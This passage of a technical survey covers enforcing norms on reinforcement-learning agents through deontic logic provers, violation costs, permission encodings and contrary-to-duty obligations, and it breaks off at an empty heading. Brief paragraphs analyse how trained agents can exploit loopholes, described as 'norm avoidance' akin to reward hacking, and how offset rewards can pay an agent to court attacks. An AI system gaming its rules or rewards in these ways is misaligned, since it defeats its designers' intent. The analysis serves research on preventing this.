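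Before each move, the supervisor does the following:

1. One translator turns the state of the game, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, into facts. Another turns the norms into rules.
2. SPINdle derives the obligations and prohibitions that hold in that state.
3. The supervisor removes every forbidden action.
4. The agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest Q-value.

The ghosts move at random, so it's uncertain whether a step will end in a collision. The supervisor treats any step that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating one. The logic has no probabilities, so a small risk counts the same as a certainty.

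Sometimes every available action violates a norm, a situation called normative deadlock. Pac-Man is in one when it stands in a corridor with an edible ghost on each side, because even standing still could lead to a collision. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". For each action, it adds an obligation to take that action to the facts, runs SPINdle again, and computes

score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

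It keeps the actions with the highest score and lets the agent choose among them.

This score can favour an action that violates more norms. An action that complies with three norms and breaks two scores 1, while an action that complies with one and breaks one scores 0. The supervisor would recommend the first action because its extra compliance outweighs its extra violation. Neufeld's 2024 paper drops the credit for compliance and defines the least bad actions as those with the fewest violations.

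The 2024 paper also fixes the test for forbidden actions. The original supervisor removes an action only if SPINdle proves that the action itself is forbidden, so a designer has to translate bans on abstract concepts into bans on concrete actions. For example, if jaywalking counts as breaking the law, the designer adds a rule that derives a duty not to jaywalk from a duty not to break the law.

That method doesn't work for positive duties. Suppose the merchant has a duty to negotiate, and both unloading its goods and singing count as negotiating. Translating the duty in the same way would make both actions obligatory. But the merchant can take only one action at a time, and the supervisor's built-in rules forbid all other actions when one is obligatory, so each obligation would forbid the other acceptable action. Under the 2024 definition, SPINdle assumes that the merchant has taken a particular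 action and checks whether it has negotiated, so unloading and singing both satisfy the duty.

A supervisor has some practical advantages over a trained-in cost. Its operators can change the norms without retraining the agent, and it can save a report of the relevant facts and norms whenever a violation occurs. It is also fairly fast. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the longer account of the Pac-Man tests, reports that SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions, from theories that rarely had more than 50 rules. Choosing a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds.

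The main weakness is that the agent learned its policy without the norms and doesn't plan around them. Neufeld imagines a self-driving car whose best route uses a private road it is forbidden to enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back, although it could have taken a legal route from the start. If the street leading to the entrance is one-way, turning back is also illegal, and the car is in a deadlock.

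Something similar happened in a Pac-Man variant with extra forbidden areas. The supervisor blocked the move that the policy ranked highest, and the next-ranked move was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man could then stay in place until a ghost ate it. The experimenters could prevent some deadlocks by forbidding Pac-Man to enter places where ghosts might trap it, but they had to identify those places themselves.

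Another solution is to check the norms inside a planner that looks several steps ahead. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a 3 × 3 grid with a forbidden centre cell. The planner predicts the results of up to three pushes and checks each predicted position against rules in defeasible deontic logic. One version discards every push that would break the ban. Another penalises such a push by the equivalent of half a cell's width of progress towards the goal.

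| Use of the prover's verdict | Runs that obeyed the ban | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 11.3% | 99.8% |
| Charged as a cost | 44.8% | 95.8% |
| Used to discard pushes | 65.5% | 66.2% |

Success is low in the last row partly because other rules in the experiment can freeze the robot after a violation. Compliance is low because the planner estimates the cube's position from camera images and sometimes gets it wrong. With exact positions from the simulator, compliance with the law rose to 93%. Because of these errors, the system also detected violations that hadn't happened. In the version that discards pushes, a rule requiring the robot to leave the forbidden cell came into force 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the cell.

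The definition of the labels mattered about as much as their accuracy. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs by the position of the cube's centre between pushes, instead of by its whole area along the whole path, compliance in the version that discards pushes rose from 65.5% to 97.8%. The logic can't determine which reading of "in the cell" is right, because it takes the labels as given.

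### Charging the agent during training

Norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, uses the prover's conclusions as a training signal. The agent pays a fixed penalty for an action that violates the normative system and nothing for any other action. In terms of violation costs:

C(s, a) = 1 if viol(s, a) contains at least one violation, and 0 otherwise

(The 2022 version charged only for actions that SPINdle proved to be forbidden. The formula uses the 2024 definition of a violation.)

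The agent learns two sets of Q-values. Q_N estimates the discounted total of future penalties, counted as negative numbers, and Q_x estimates the discounted reward from the agent's task. In each state, the agent finds the actions with the highest Q_N and picks the one among them with the highest Q_x. This is thresholded lexicographic Q-learning with a threshold of 0 for the norms. Since Q_N can't rise above 0, the threshold has no effect, and the agent puts the norms first.

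With this ranking, the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every penalty by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected total by the same constant. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1, a policy that violates the norms at steps 2 and 5 has a value of −1.40, and one that violates them only at step 3 has a value of −0.73. With a penalty of 500, the values are −700 and −365, so the second policy is still better.

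The size of the penalty matters again if the designer adds the penalties to the task reward, because a large enough task reward can then outweigh them. It also matters if the threshold is below 0. With a threshold of −1, the policy with one violation would be good enough at a penalty of 1 but not at a penalty of 500.

With this ranking, the designer does not have to find a penalty weight, but the agent cannot trade violations against reward. It would give up its entire task to avoid even a tiny increase in expected violations, however large the reward. Neufeld acknowledges that some tasks may be important enough to justify a violation and leaves this problem to future work.

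Training also gives the agent a reason to look for exceptions. If U-turns are legal, a car that learned under the rules above could get past a red light without incurring any cost by turning right, making a U-turn on the side street, and turning right again. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in ways its designer didn't intend. A supervised agent that learned without norms has no such incentive, because nothing in its training made exceptions valuable.

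### Counting violations

The binary cost is the same for an action that breaks one norm as for an action that breaks five. In a deadlock, therefore, the agent has no reason to keep the norms that it still can. As with Anderson's single sanction, a merchant under attack pays the same whether it fights or surrenders its goods. Neufeld's 2024 paper adds a violation count, VC(s, a), which is the number of members of viol(s, a). The agent now chooses its action in three stages:

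1. Find the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, keep those with the lowest violation count.
3. Among these, take the one with the highest Q_x, choosing at random if several are equal.

Q_N comes first because an action that looks harmless now can lead to more violations later. Neufeld tested this on a map with four dangerous areas, where the merchant could either enter the second area or avoid it and be forced through two others later. The merchant entered the second area and violated the norms fewer times overall. Because of discounting, it would have made the opposite choice if the two later areas had been far enough away.

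The violation count itself doesn't look ahead. It only breaks ties between actions at the current step. Suppose a merchant comes to a fork where both roads are legal to enter. The next step breaks one norm on the left road and three on the right, and after that neither road involves any violations. With γ = 0.9, the merchant has these values to go on:

| Road | Q_N at the fork | Violation count at the fork | Discounted number of norms broken |
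|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right | −0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The two roads have the same violation count at the first two stages, so the merchant takes whichever gives the higher reward. If that is the right-hand road, the merchant breaks three norms when it could have broken one, because the counts differ only after it has chosen.

The agent can also choose the road with more violations when there is no tie. Suppose taking the left road instead breaks one norm at each of the next two steps. Its Q_N is then −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71, so the merchant takes the right road whatever the rewards and breaks three norms instead of two. Neufeld proves that the three-stage policy minimises what the paper calls an expected count of violations, but the formula adds 1 for each *step* with a violation, however many norms the agent breaks in it.

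Estimation errors can also break ties. In a small deterministic game, the learned Q_N values of two equally bad actions can become exactly equal. With random events, or with a neural network instead of a table, estimation errors would usually leave one value slightly higher, and the agent would choose that action without using the count.

An obvious remedy is to use the count as the training cost, which would make Q_N −0.9 on the left road and −2.7 on the right. Neufeld is wary of graded penalties because they bring back the problem of choosing magnitudes. Under lexicographic learning, though, only the relative sizes of the penalties have to be chosen, because their overall scale still makes no difference.

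A plain count treats all violations as equal, which has odd effects. If the rule base contains both "be environmentally friendly" and "do not deforest", cutting down a tree counts as two violations, but with only one of these norms it counts as one. Two rules that require the same thing, such as r3 and r5 above, never count as more than one violation, because viol(s, a) lists broken requirements rather than broken rules. A driver who ignores both the red light and the officer therefore has the same count as one who ignores only the light.

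In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) avoid equal counts by giving each norm a weight and choosing the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Their logic is simpler than defeasible deontic logic and reduces to ordinary propositional logic. It also uses the weights to handle exceptions, so the designer must choose weights that make each exception outweigh the norm it limits, whereas in defeasible deontic logic the designer only has to specify which rule is stronger.

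### Running the prover before training

A theorem prover that takes a millisecond per query is cheap for an agent that has finished learning, but training can require millions of steps. Many of the queries are also redundant, since the prover's answer depends only on the labels and the action. Neufeld's 2024 paper therefore computes all the answers in advance and stores them in a table called a normative filter:

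1. List the labels that occur in the rules.
2. For every possible set of these labels, and for every action, run SPINdle and count the violations.
3. During training, look up the count instead of running SPINdle.

The rules for the merchant's duties to avoid danger and to negotiate when attacked use only two labels, at_danger and attacked, which give four label sets, each combined with every action. Neufeld built the filter in 484 milliseconds. Training for 500 episodes then took 3.34 milliseconds instead of 732.62, and training for 3,000 took 20.85 instead of 4,541.65, both reductions of more than 99.5%. When the time to build the filter is included, the reduction is about a third for 500 episodes and 89% for 3,000. The filter starts to save time after about 330 episodes.

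The number of label sets doubles with each added label. With 8 actions and SPINdle's average time from the Pac-Man tests, a filter would take about 9 seconds to build for 10 labels, about two and a half hours for 20, and more than three months for 30. Many of these sets are impossible, such as those that put a merchant at home and at the market at once, and leaving them out would shorten the build. Precomputing also saves little time when the rest of the system is slow. The robot planner of Waldner and colleagues takes 16.6 milliseconds for each legal decision and 12.5 seconds to plan each push.

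In their 2022 paper on temporal logic, Neufeld and colleagues had used the same kind of enumeration to produce a formula instead of a table. Their algorithm FindBadStates runs SPINdle on every set of labels and collects the sets where something is obligatory but not provable. It then writes a safety formula that forbids all of them:

□¬(all the labels in bad set 1) ∧ □¬(all the labels in bad set 2) ∧ …

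Existing tools for safe reinforcement learning, such as shields, can enforce formulas of this kind. A shield blocks actions that are likely to violate the formula. The shield software was still in development, so the researchers picked the best compliant routes for the merchant by hand.

The published formula is sometimes too strict because it includes only the labels present in a bad set, not the absent ones. Suppose a park is closed to everyone without a permit. The set {in_park} is bad and {in_park, has_permit} is fine, but the formula contains □¬in_park, which forbids permit holders from entering too. Adding the absent labels solves this by changing the constraint to □¬(in_park ∧ ¬has_permit). The paper's proof that the formula matches the norms exactly does not account for such cases.

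Norms about actions are harder to handle because FindBadStates uses only state labels. If a car at a red light has a duty to stop, the algorithm classifies its state as bad because the labels don't show that it will stop. A second algorithm, ClassifyActions, reruns SPINdle with each action added to the facts. It removes a state from the bad list if some action would comply there, and lists the actions that would cause a violation in an otherwise acceptable state.

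The safety formula still cannot represent actions directly, so the algorithm describes each action by the labels before and after it. Cutting down a tree becomes "at a tree now, and at a piece of wood at the next step". But a merchant that walks from a tree to a neighbouring square that already has wood on it fits the same description, so a ban on cutting trees would also ban that walk. The normative filter avoids this problem because it lists actions by name. It also keeps a count of violations, whereas the formula only separates compliant from non-compliant behaviour.

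Neither method can handle deadlines by itself, because the current labels don't record the past. At sunset, the filter gives the same violation count to a merchant that has visited the market and one that hasn't. Running SPINdle at every step would not help, because it receives the same labels. Neufeld lists obligations over time among the things the supervisor cannot handle.

The Pac-Man tests contain a partial solution. In some of them, the norms changed once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, so the translator added a fact such as "has eaten a blue ghost" to every later state of the game. An automaton could maintain a similar fact, such as "still owes a visit to the market", and the prover would then determine whether an exception or a stronger norm excuses the missed visit. The agent would need to see the same fact during training, as it does in the product process. Each added fact would also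 double the number of label sets in the filter.

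## Permissions and exceptions

Nobody can violate a permission, so it has no violation automaton. A weak permission has a cost of 0, but a strong permission has to lower the cost of violating some other norm. Designers can make that change in the other norm's formula, in the reward, or in the rule base from which a theorem prover derives the costs.

In the restraining-bolt papers, Neufeld and colleagues treat every permission as an exception to an obligation or a prohibition. They note that the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā recognises no other kind of permission. In their test case, the merchant must not cut trees except when it carries no wood.

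### Three encodings of one exception

The simplest method is to write the exception into the prohibition's condition. Neufeld and colleagues (2022) replace an obligation O(p|⊤) and a permission to do otherwise when q holds with a single obligation, O(p|¬q). The merchant's two norms become F(extract|at_tree ∧ has_wood), with the violation specification ◇(at_tree ∧ has_wood ∧ extract). The merchant isn't penalized for extracting wood from the first tree, because the prohibition applies only once it has wood.

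Some laws already have this form. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses an Australian act that bans people from credit activities if they have no licence. The same section then lists further exceptions for people without a licence, and each one would make the trigger longer. Neufeld and colleagues call such rewriting "tedious, but not impossible". The rewriting also hides where each condition came from, so anyone who repeals a permission has to work out which part of the trigger to delete.

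The 2024 restraining-bolts paper leaves the prohibition alone and adds an offsetting reward. Its exception specification becomes true when the agent does what the permission allows:

| Specification | Formula | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| Exception | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |

Cutting the first tree makes both formulas true, and the two amounts cancel out. Cutting another tree while carrying wood makes only the violation specification true, so the merchant loses 100. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant cut exactly one tree.

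The two amounts have to match. With an offset of 60, a permitted tree would still carry a penalty of 40, so the permission would reduce the penalty without removing it. With an offset of 120, the merchant would earn 20 points each time it used the permission, on top of the value of the wood.

The offset also depends on resetting the automata. Without resets, both formulas would stay true after the first tree, and the merchant would receive −100 and +100 at every later step. Cutting a second tree would not change either formula's truth value, so after one permitted tree, the merchant could cut any others without a net penalty.

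The third encoding uses defeasible deontic logic, where Neufeld represents permissions as defeaters. The merchant needs two rules:

- at_tree ⇒O ¬extract
- at_tree, ¬has_wood ⇝O extract

Under the proof rules described earlier, the defeater blocks the prohibition whenever the merchant carries no wood. The prover then finds no violation, so the cost of the first tree is 0 from the start and needs no offset.

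Replacing the defeater with an ordinary rule would turn the permission into an obligation. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If the exception were an obligation rule stronger than the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn. Likewise, the merchant would have to cut down a tree.

A rule base can also derive one permission from another. In the simplest version of the 2022 game, only picking up wood counted as deforestation. The merchant kept cutting trees for the small reward and left the wood on the ground. Neufeld and colleagues then made cutting count as deforestation too, and added a rule that a merchant with permission to pick up wood also has permission to cut it. In the other two encodings, a person has to work out such consequences and write them into the formulas.

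### When the encodings give different costs

On the wood rule alone, the three encodings give the same costs. They can differ when a second permission overlaps with the first. Suppose the merchant may also cut any dead tree, and each permission has its own offset of 100:

| What the merchant does | Charge with the exceptions in the trigger | Charge with offsets | Charge with defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
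| Cuts a living tree, carrying no wood | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 |
| Cuts a living tree, carrying wood | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cuts a dead tree, carrying wood | 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 |
| Cuts a dead tree, carrying no wood | 0 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 | 0 |

In the last case, the merchant has two permissions for one act and makes a profit of 100. A single exception specification with the condition "no wood or a dead tree" would prevent this. But the designer would then have to check every new permission against the existing ones, which removes much of the advantage of keeping permissions separate.

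A defeater can block more rules than intended. Suppose a village bans all cutting in its sacred grove. The defeater for merchants without wood blocks every rule against cutting, including this one, unless the designer ranks the village's ban above it. The offset cancels only the penalty for the general ban, so a merchant that cuts its first tree in the grove gets back those 100 points but still incurs the penalty for the grove.

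Deadlines cause a more serious problem for offsets. The published exception specifications cover only punctual obligations, where the violation and the exception occur at the same step. Suppose a designer extends the method to the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset, and excuses a merchant that bandits attack on the way. An obvious exception specification is

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U attack))

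This formula becomes true at the moment of the attack, but the violation specification becomes true only at sunset. Suppose the attack comes at step 5, sunset is at step 10, both weights are 100 and γ = 0.9. (The papers contain no such example, so these figures are a new calculation.)

| What happens | Offset at step 5 | Penalty at step 10 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, market missed | +59.05 | −34.87 | +24.18 |
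| Attack, market reached in time | +59.05 | 0 | +59.05 |
| No attack, market missed | 0 | −34.87 | −34.87 |
| No attack, market reached in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merchant that uses its excuse gains about 24 points because discounting shrinks the later penalty more than the earlier offset. The result in the second row doesn't depend on discounting. There the merchant collects an offset for a violation that never happens, so it has a reason to seek out bandits. It could also go home and get attacked again, collecting another offset each time, while the sunset penalty would come only once. Rewards for compliance gave agents a similar reason to prolong the game.

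The offset works again if the exception specification waits until sunset:

◇(at_home ∧ ((¬at_market ∧ ¬sundown) U (attack ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))))

This formula becomes true at sunset if bandits have attacked the merchant since it left home and it hasn't reached the market. The automaton has to record the attack, so even with resets it needs three states: no visit owed, a visit owed, and a visit owed but excused. Writing the exception into the violation specification is easier. An attack then ends the duty just as a visit to the market does, and the automaton needs only two states.

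Offsets also weaken Neufeld and colleagues' guarantee that a maximally compliant policy minimises violation counts. A permitted first tree still makes ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) true, so it counts as a violation under the theorem. A merchant that never cuts a tree would have a count of 0, so one that uses its permission would not be maximally compliant. In the paper's example, the researchers compute a weight of 88.1 for the prohibition and give the exception the opposite weight, −88.1. The trained merchant behaves as intended, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. If the exception were part of the trigger, the count would be right and the theorem would apply.

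Budgets have the same problem. If the ban on cutting has a budget of 0, cutting the first tree exceeds it, because the offset changes the reward but not the violation cost. A designer could subtract exceptions from violations and set a budget for the difference, but the difference could be negative. In the sunset example, a merchant that survives an attack and reaches the market in time would have a total cost of −0.59, so it could later miss a deadline without an excuse and still stay within a budget of 0.

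Neufeld and colleagues keep the exception specification in their 2026 work on deep learning agents, and report that they know of no other deep reinforcement learning method with explicit norms that can handle permissions. (How often a trained agent makes use of its permissions is a separate question, which their Pac-Man experiments address.)

### Permissions that start or end during a run

The 2025 paper includes a permission that isn't in force from the start. The merchant may cut a tree when it carries no wood, but only after 15 time steps. To implement this, Neufeld and colleagues give each norm its own Q-function and combine them only when the agent chooses an action. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that automaton i will signal, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

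Q(s, a) − Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(t) Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Q is the ordinary Q-function for the merchant's task, and fᵢ(t) is 1 when norm i is in force at step t and 0 otherwise. The prohibition has a weight of 88.1 and is always in force. The permission has a weight of −88.1 and takes effect at step 15. The merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, cut the second after the permission had taken effect, and left the rest alone.

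The same switch can suspend a prohibition or bring it back. An agent that has already learned a Q-function for the norm doesn't have to learn it again from scratch. The other weights may need adjusting, because a penalty large enough alongside one set of norms may be too small alongside another. The researchers compute weights in two stages. A slow stage finds the policies that are best for some choice of weights, and then a faster linear program finds the smallest weights that make the agent prefer the right policy. After a norm changes, it may be enough to rerun the linear program.

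This method has limits that don't show up in the merchant's short game. Each Q-function predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following the policy it learned in training. If the agent learned to stay out of dangerous areas and the designer then suspends that norm, its Q-values are still based on avoiding danger from the next step on, so they may undervalue a route through several dangerous squares. If the Q-values are accurate, choosing actions by the new weights will do at least as well under those weights as keeping the old policy. But it may not find the best policy, and further training could improve it.

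The switch also doesn't account for future changes in permissions. At step 14, the formula leaves out the permission that starts at step 15, so a merchant standing beside a tree has no reason to wait. The opposite mistake can happen when a permission is about to end. At step 10, a merchant might set out for a tree eight steps away because cutting it is currently permitted, and arrive to find that the permission ended at step 15. If the designer knows the dates in advance, it is better to include the time in the agent's state and write the dates into the trigger, so that the agent can plan around them. The switch is more useful for changes that nobody could foresee during training.

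There is also a small numerical risk, because the prohibition and the permission have separate Q-functions that must cancel when the merchant considers cutting a first tree. With a weight of 88.1, an error of 0.05 in one estimate changes the total by 4.4 points. Ordinary Q-learning can make such errors very small in a deterministic game, but a neural network might not.

### What a cost of zero leaves out

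All three encodings give a cost of 0 both to permitted actions and to actions that no norm mentions. The difference between a permitted action and an unmentioned one matters when the norms change, for example if the owner of the forest explicitly permits the merchant to dig for ore, although no rule bans it, and a new owner later prohibits digging.

If the designer writes exceptions into triggers, the permission couldn't be recorded before there was a prohibition, so the new ban applies in full. An offset would be worse, because without a penalty to cancel, it would give the merchant 100 points for every rock. The designer would have to leave it out until the ban was added. A defeater can be in the rule base from the beginning. It has no effect until someone adds the ban, and then it blocks the ban unless the new owner ranks the ban above it. If the ban is blocked, the costs stay the same,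 so a trained merchant doesn't need to learn anything new.

Protection of this kind is one reason why some philosophers think that permissions do more than create exceptions. In 2003, the logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre distinguished three kinds of permission. Governatori and colleagues restate the definitions, which use a set G of obligations and a set P of explicit permissions:

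- *Negative permission*: an action is permitted in a situation if G does not prohibit it there. This is weak permission.
- *Static permission*: an action is permitted if it would follow as a duty from G together with one permission from P, treated as if it were an obligation. For example, a merchant that may cut a tree when it has no wood may also do so when it has no wood and it is raining.
- *Dynamic permission*: an action is permitted if prohibiting it would, together with G, also prohibit something that P permits. If P permits digging for ore, a lawmaker cannot ban all extraction without contradicting P.

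People use static permission to judge an action under the current norms, while lawmakers use dynamic permission to see which new prohibitions would conflict with existing permissions. Of negative, static and dynamic permission, only negative permission can be read directly from a table of costs, and dynamic permission concerns costs that nobody has set yet.

The definition of dynamic permission doesn't work for the merchant's wood rule, because G already prohibits cutting a first tree, which P permits. Adding another prohibition would leave that conflict in place, so every action would count as dynamically permitted. Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* avoids this by giving permissions priority and removing obligations that conflict with them. An action is an "exemption" if the full set of obligations prohibits it but the reduced set does not. Cutting a first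 tree is an exemption, and it is also the kind of act that an exception specification detects. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) list exception and derogation as separate varieties of permission, alongside the three from 2003.

Whether a cost of 0 loses anything important depends partly on an older dispute, which Governatori and colleagues summarise. The legal theorists Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio held that legal permissions are exceptions to opposing obligations. If so, an encoding that handles the exceptions correctly loses little. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that "permitted" has only one meaning when a lawmaker uses it to prescribe. On their view, the distinction between weak and strong permission belongs to descriptions of a normative system, where it records how a permission came about. But Bulygin also argued that permissions can prevent later prohibitions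 from taking effect. The ore case supports this point, because two merchants can have the same costs today but different costs after the same change in the law. Today's costs therefore leave out part of the permission's content.

Permissions can also trigger duties. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Deontic Argumentation* (2025), discuss the *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned in 2019 from rescuing migrants in waters near its coast. Maritime law required nearby ships to help a vessel in distress. By a further rule, any ship with permission not to help had to alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Suppose that neither the ban nor the duty to help overrides the other, and that the ship alerts the authorities but stays to help. If the conflict leaves it with a weak permission not to help, it has broken the rule about keeping clear. If the conflict creates no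 permission, it has not. (An Italian court later held that maritime law prevailed in this case.)

Governatori and Rotolo show that two standard methods for weighing competing arguments never derive a weak permission from such a conflict, and they construct a method that does. The choice of method affects a learning agent's costs because it determines whether another norm applies, even though the permission itself has no cost. If not helping had a cost of 0, the agent's designer would still have to decide whether the 0 means that the ship has permission not to help, or only that the prover could not establish a duty to help.

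Some permissions come in an order of preference. Under US copyright law, a copyright owner can recover actual damages from an infringer or choose statutory damages instead, usually between $750 and $30,000 per work. Governatori and colleagues represent this as a sequence in which the second permission takes effect if the first fails. They also note that the owner's right creates an obligation for the infringer to pay. If the owner were a learning agent, both options would have a violation cost of 0, and the owner's costs would not include the order of the options or the infringer's obligation.

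## Duties that arise from a violation

A copyright infringer has a duty to pay damages only because they have already broken the law. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the merchant's duty to hand over its goods once it is in a dangerous area. People deal with such duties every day, but logicians have struggled with them for decades. They cause similar difficulties for anyone who tries to write a normative system as a single formula or a single cost.

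### Two puzzles

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a set of four sentences that seem perfectly consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives them roughly as follows:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
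4. Jones doesn't go.

In standard deontic logic, a statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and there must be at least one ideal world. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) points out that a statement and its negation therefore can't both be obligatory, because both would have to be true in the same world.

The most natural translation of the four sentences is O(go), O(go → tell), ¬go → O(¬tell) and ¬go. Sentences 1 and 2 imply O(tell), because in every ideal world Jones goes, and if he goes he tells. But sentences 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell), which contradicts O(tell).

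Translating either sentence 2 or sentence 3 differently removes the contradiction but makes that sentence redundant. If sentence 2 becomes go → O(tell), it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from sentence 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world. Neither result is acceptable, since each of Chisholm's sentences seems to add something.

James Forrester's 1984 "gentle murder" puzzle uses only two norms. Smith ought not to kill, but if he kills, he ought to kill gently. If Smith does kill, then, he ought to kill gently. Nobody can kill gently without killing, and in standard deontic logic, whatever follows from an obligatory statement is also obligatory, so Smith ought to kill.

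Standard deontic logic has this problem because it only sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal. A gentle murder and a brutal one are both non-ideal, so the logic has no way to rank one above the other. Costs can do this easily. For Chisholm's puzzle, let w₁ be the penalty weight for not going, w₂ for going without telling, and w₃ for telling without going:

| | Jones tells | Jones doesn't tell |
|---|---|---|
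| Jones goes | 0 | w₂ |
| Jones stays at home | w₁ + w₃ | w₁ |

The lowest-cost outcome is that Jones tells his neighbours and goes. If he stays at home, not telling them costs less than telling them. No contradiction arises, because the costs belong to outcomes and no further duties are derived from them. No norm is redundant either, since removing any one changes the table. In the murder case, not killing costs 0, killing gently costs w₁, and killing brutally costs w₁ + w₂. Killing gently costs less than killing brutally, but it doesn't follow that Smith should kill.

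Many logicians now use a similar idea called ordering semantics, which ranks worlds from better to worse. In *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, Won uses a new puzzle, the "CTD Trilemma", to argue that ordering semantics still has difficulty representing how people naturally reason with contrary-to-duty obligations. A table of costs is also an ordering, so it probably shares this difficulty as an account of moral reasoning. A learning agent has an easier task because it only has to choose an action.

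### Why one formula can't hold both duties

A compliance specification can also describe a whole normative system. If the system contains a contrary-to-duty obligation, whoever writes the specification has to decide whether a trace complies when the agent violates the primary obligation and then fulfills the secondary one. Neufeld and colleagues proved in 2022 that either answer makes one of the two duties pointless.

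Let the primary obligation be O(p|q) and the secondary one be O(r|¬p ∧ q), which applies when q is true and p is false.

A trace is *fully compliant* if it complies with every obligation. Under this definition, deleting the secondary obligation makes no difference:

1. A trace that complies with every norm still does so if there is one norm fewer.
2. Now take any trace that complies with all the norms that remain after the deletion. It complies with the primary obligation, so q is never true while p is false.
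3. The secondary obligation therefore never comes into force, and the trace can't violate it. The trace complies with the original set of norms too.

In the murder example, someone who never kills has no use for advice on how to kill.

A trace is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with another obligation that the violation triggers. Here it is the primary obligation that makes no difference. The proof assumes that no other norm depends on the primary obligation being in force, and that the secondary obligation has no further repair of its own:

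1. A weakly compliant trace stays weakly compliant without the primary obligation, because it has one fewer violation to make up for.
2. Now take any trace that is weakly compliant with the remaining norms. Nothing could make up for a violation of the secondary obligation, so the trace must comply with it.
3. If the trace violates the primary obligation, its compliance with the secondary one makes up for that. The trace is therefore weakly compliant with the original set as well.

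(Step 1 also needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state, namely that the primary obligation isn't itself the repair for some earlier one. Otherwise deleting it would also delete that repair.)

Both proofs come down to a shortage of truth values:

| What the agent does | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the primary duty | true | true |
| Violates it and complies with the secondary duty | false | true |
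| Violates both | false | false |

Three outcomes need ranking (no violation, a repaired violation and an unrepaired violation), but a formula can only be true or false. A formula for full compliance is false for both kinds of violation, so it gives the agent no reason to repair one. A formula for weak compliance is true for both perfect behaviour and a repaired violation, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a violation it can repair.

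### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues test how each method handles this with a normative system they call "pacifist", which combines the ban on dangerous areas with the duty to surrender goods to the bandits. An agent that follows this system well should surrender its goods in the dangerous area it has to cross and stay out of the optional one, even though the route through it is more profitable.

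Neufeld and colleagues first ran their synthesis algorithm on both norms together, and it returned four bad sets of labels, in which the merchant is at danger with no goods, with wood, with ore, or with both. Forbidding all four amounts to □¬at_danger, the hard constraint that keeps the merchant at home. This constraint requires full compliance, and, as expected from the proof, the duty to surrender has disappeared.

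They then switched to weak compliance by deleting the ban. The algorithm now produced a formula equivalent to

□(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ ○empty))

where "empty" means that the merchant carries nothing. In other words, whenever the merchant is in danger, it must have goods now and none at the next step. The best route under this formula goes through both dangerous areas. The merchant still earns points for extracting and picking up resources that it later gives away, which probably makes the detour worthwhile.

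Read literally, this formula still forbids dangerous squares. Unloading takes a step, after which the merchant is still on the dangerous square with nothing left to unload, so the formula is false. The problem didn't come up because the researchers picked the routes by hand. Later versions of the norm avoid this problem by applying only during an attack, which ends once the merchant unloads.

The normative supervisor did better and produced the intended behaviour in both areas.

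Neufeld reports that the merchant, when trained with a binary cost, avoided the optional area but fought the bandits in the unavoidable one. Fighting and unloading incur the same penalty there, so the merchant chooses by reward, and fighting lets it keep its goods. Breaking ties by the number of violations fixed this, because fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. The merchant also surrendered its goods each time on the map with four dangerous areas, where it entered one area voluntarily to avoid two others.

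Normative restraining bolts solve the problem with two separate violation specifications:

- ◇at_danger
- ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload)

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues gave the ban a penalty weight of 5 and the duty to surrender a weight of 120, both found by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues computed the smallest weights that would work, 2.9 and 67.7. The merchant behaved as intended with both sets of weights, although the experimenters had to keep it moving towards the market so that it wouldn't stay near home.

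| Method | Unavoidable area | Optional area |
|---|---|---|
| One formula, full compliance | never leaves home | never leaves home |
| One formula, weak compliance | surrenders | enters |
| Normative supervisor | surrenders | stays out |
| Binary cost | fights | stays out |
| Binary cost with violation count | surrenders | stays out |
| Separate weighted costs | surrenders | stays out |

### What the two weights do

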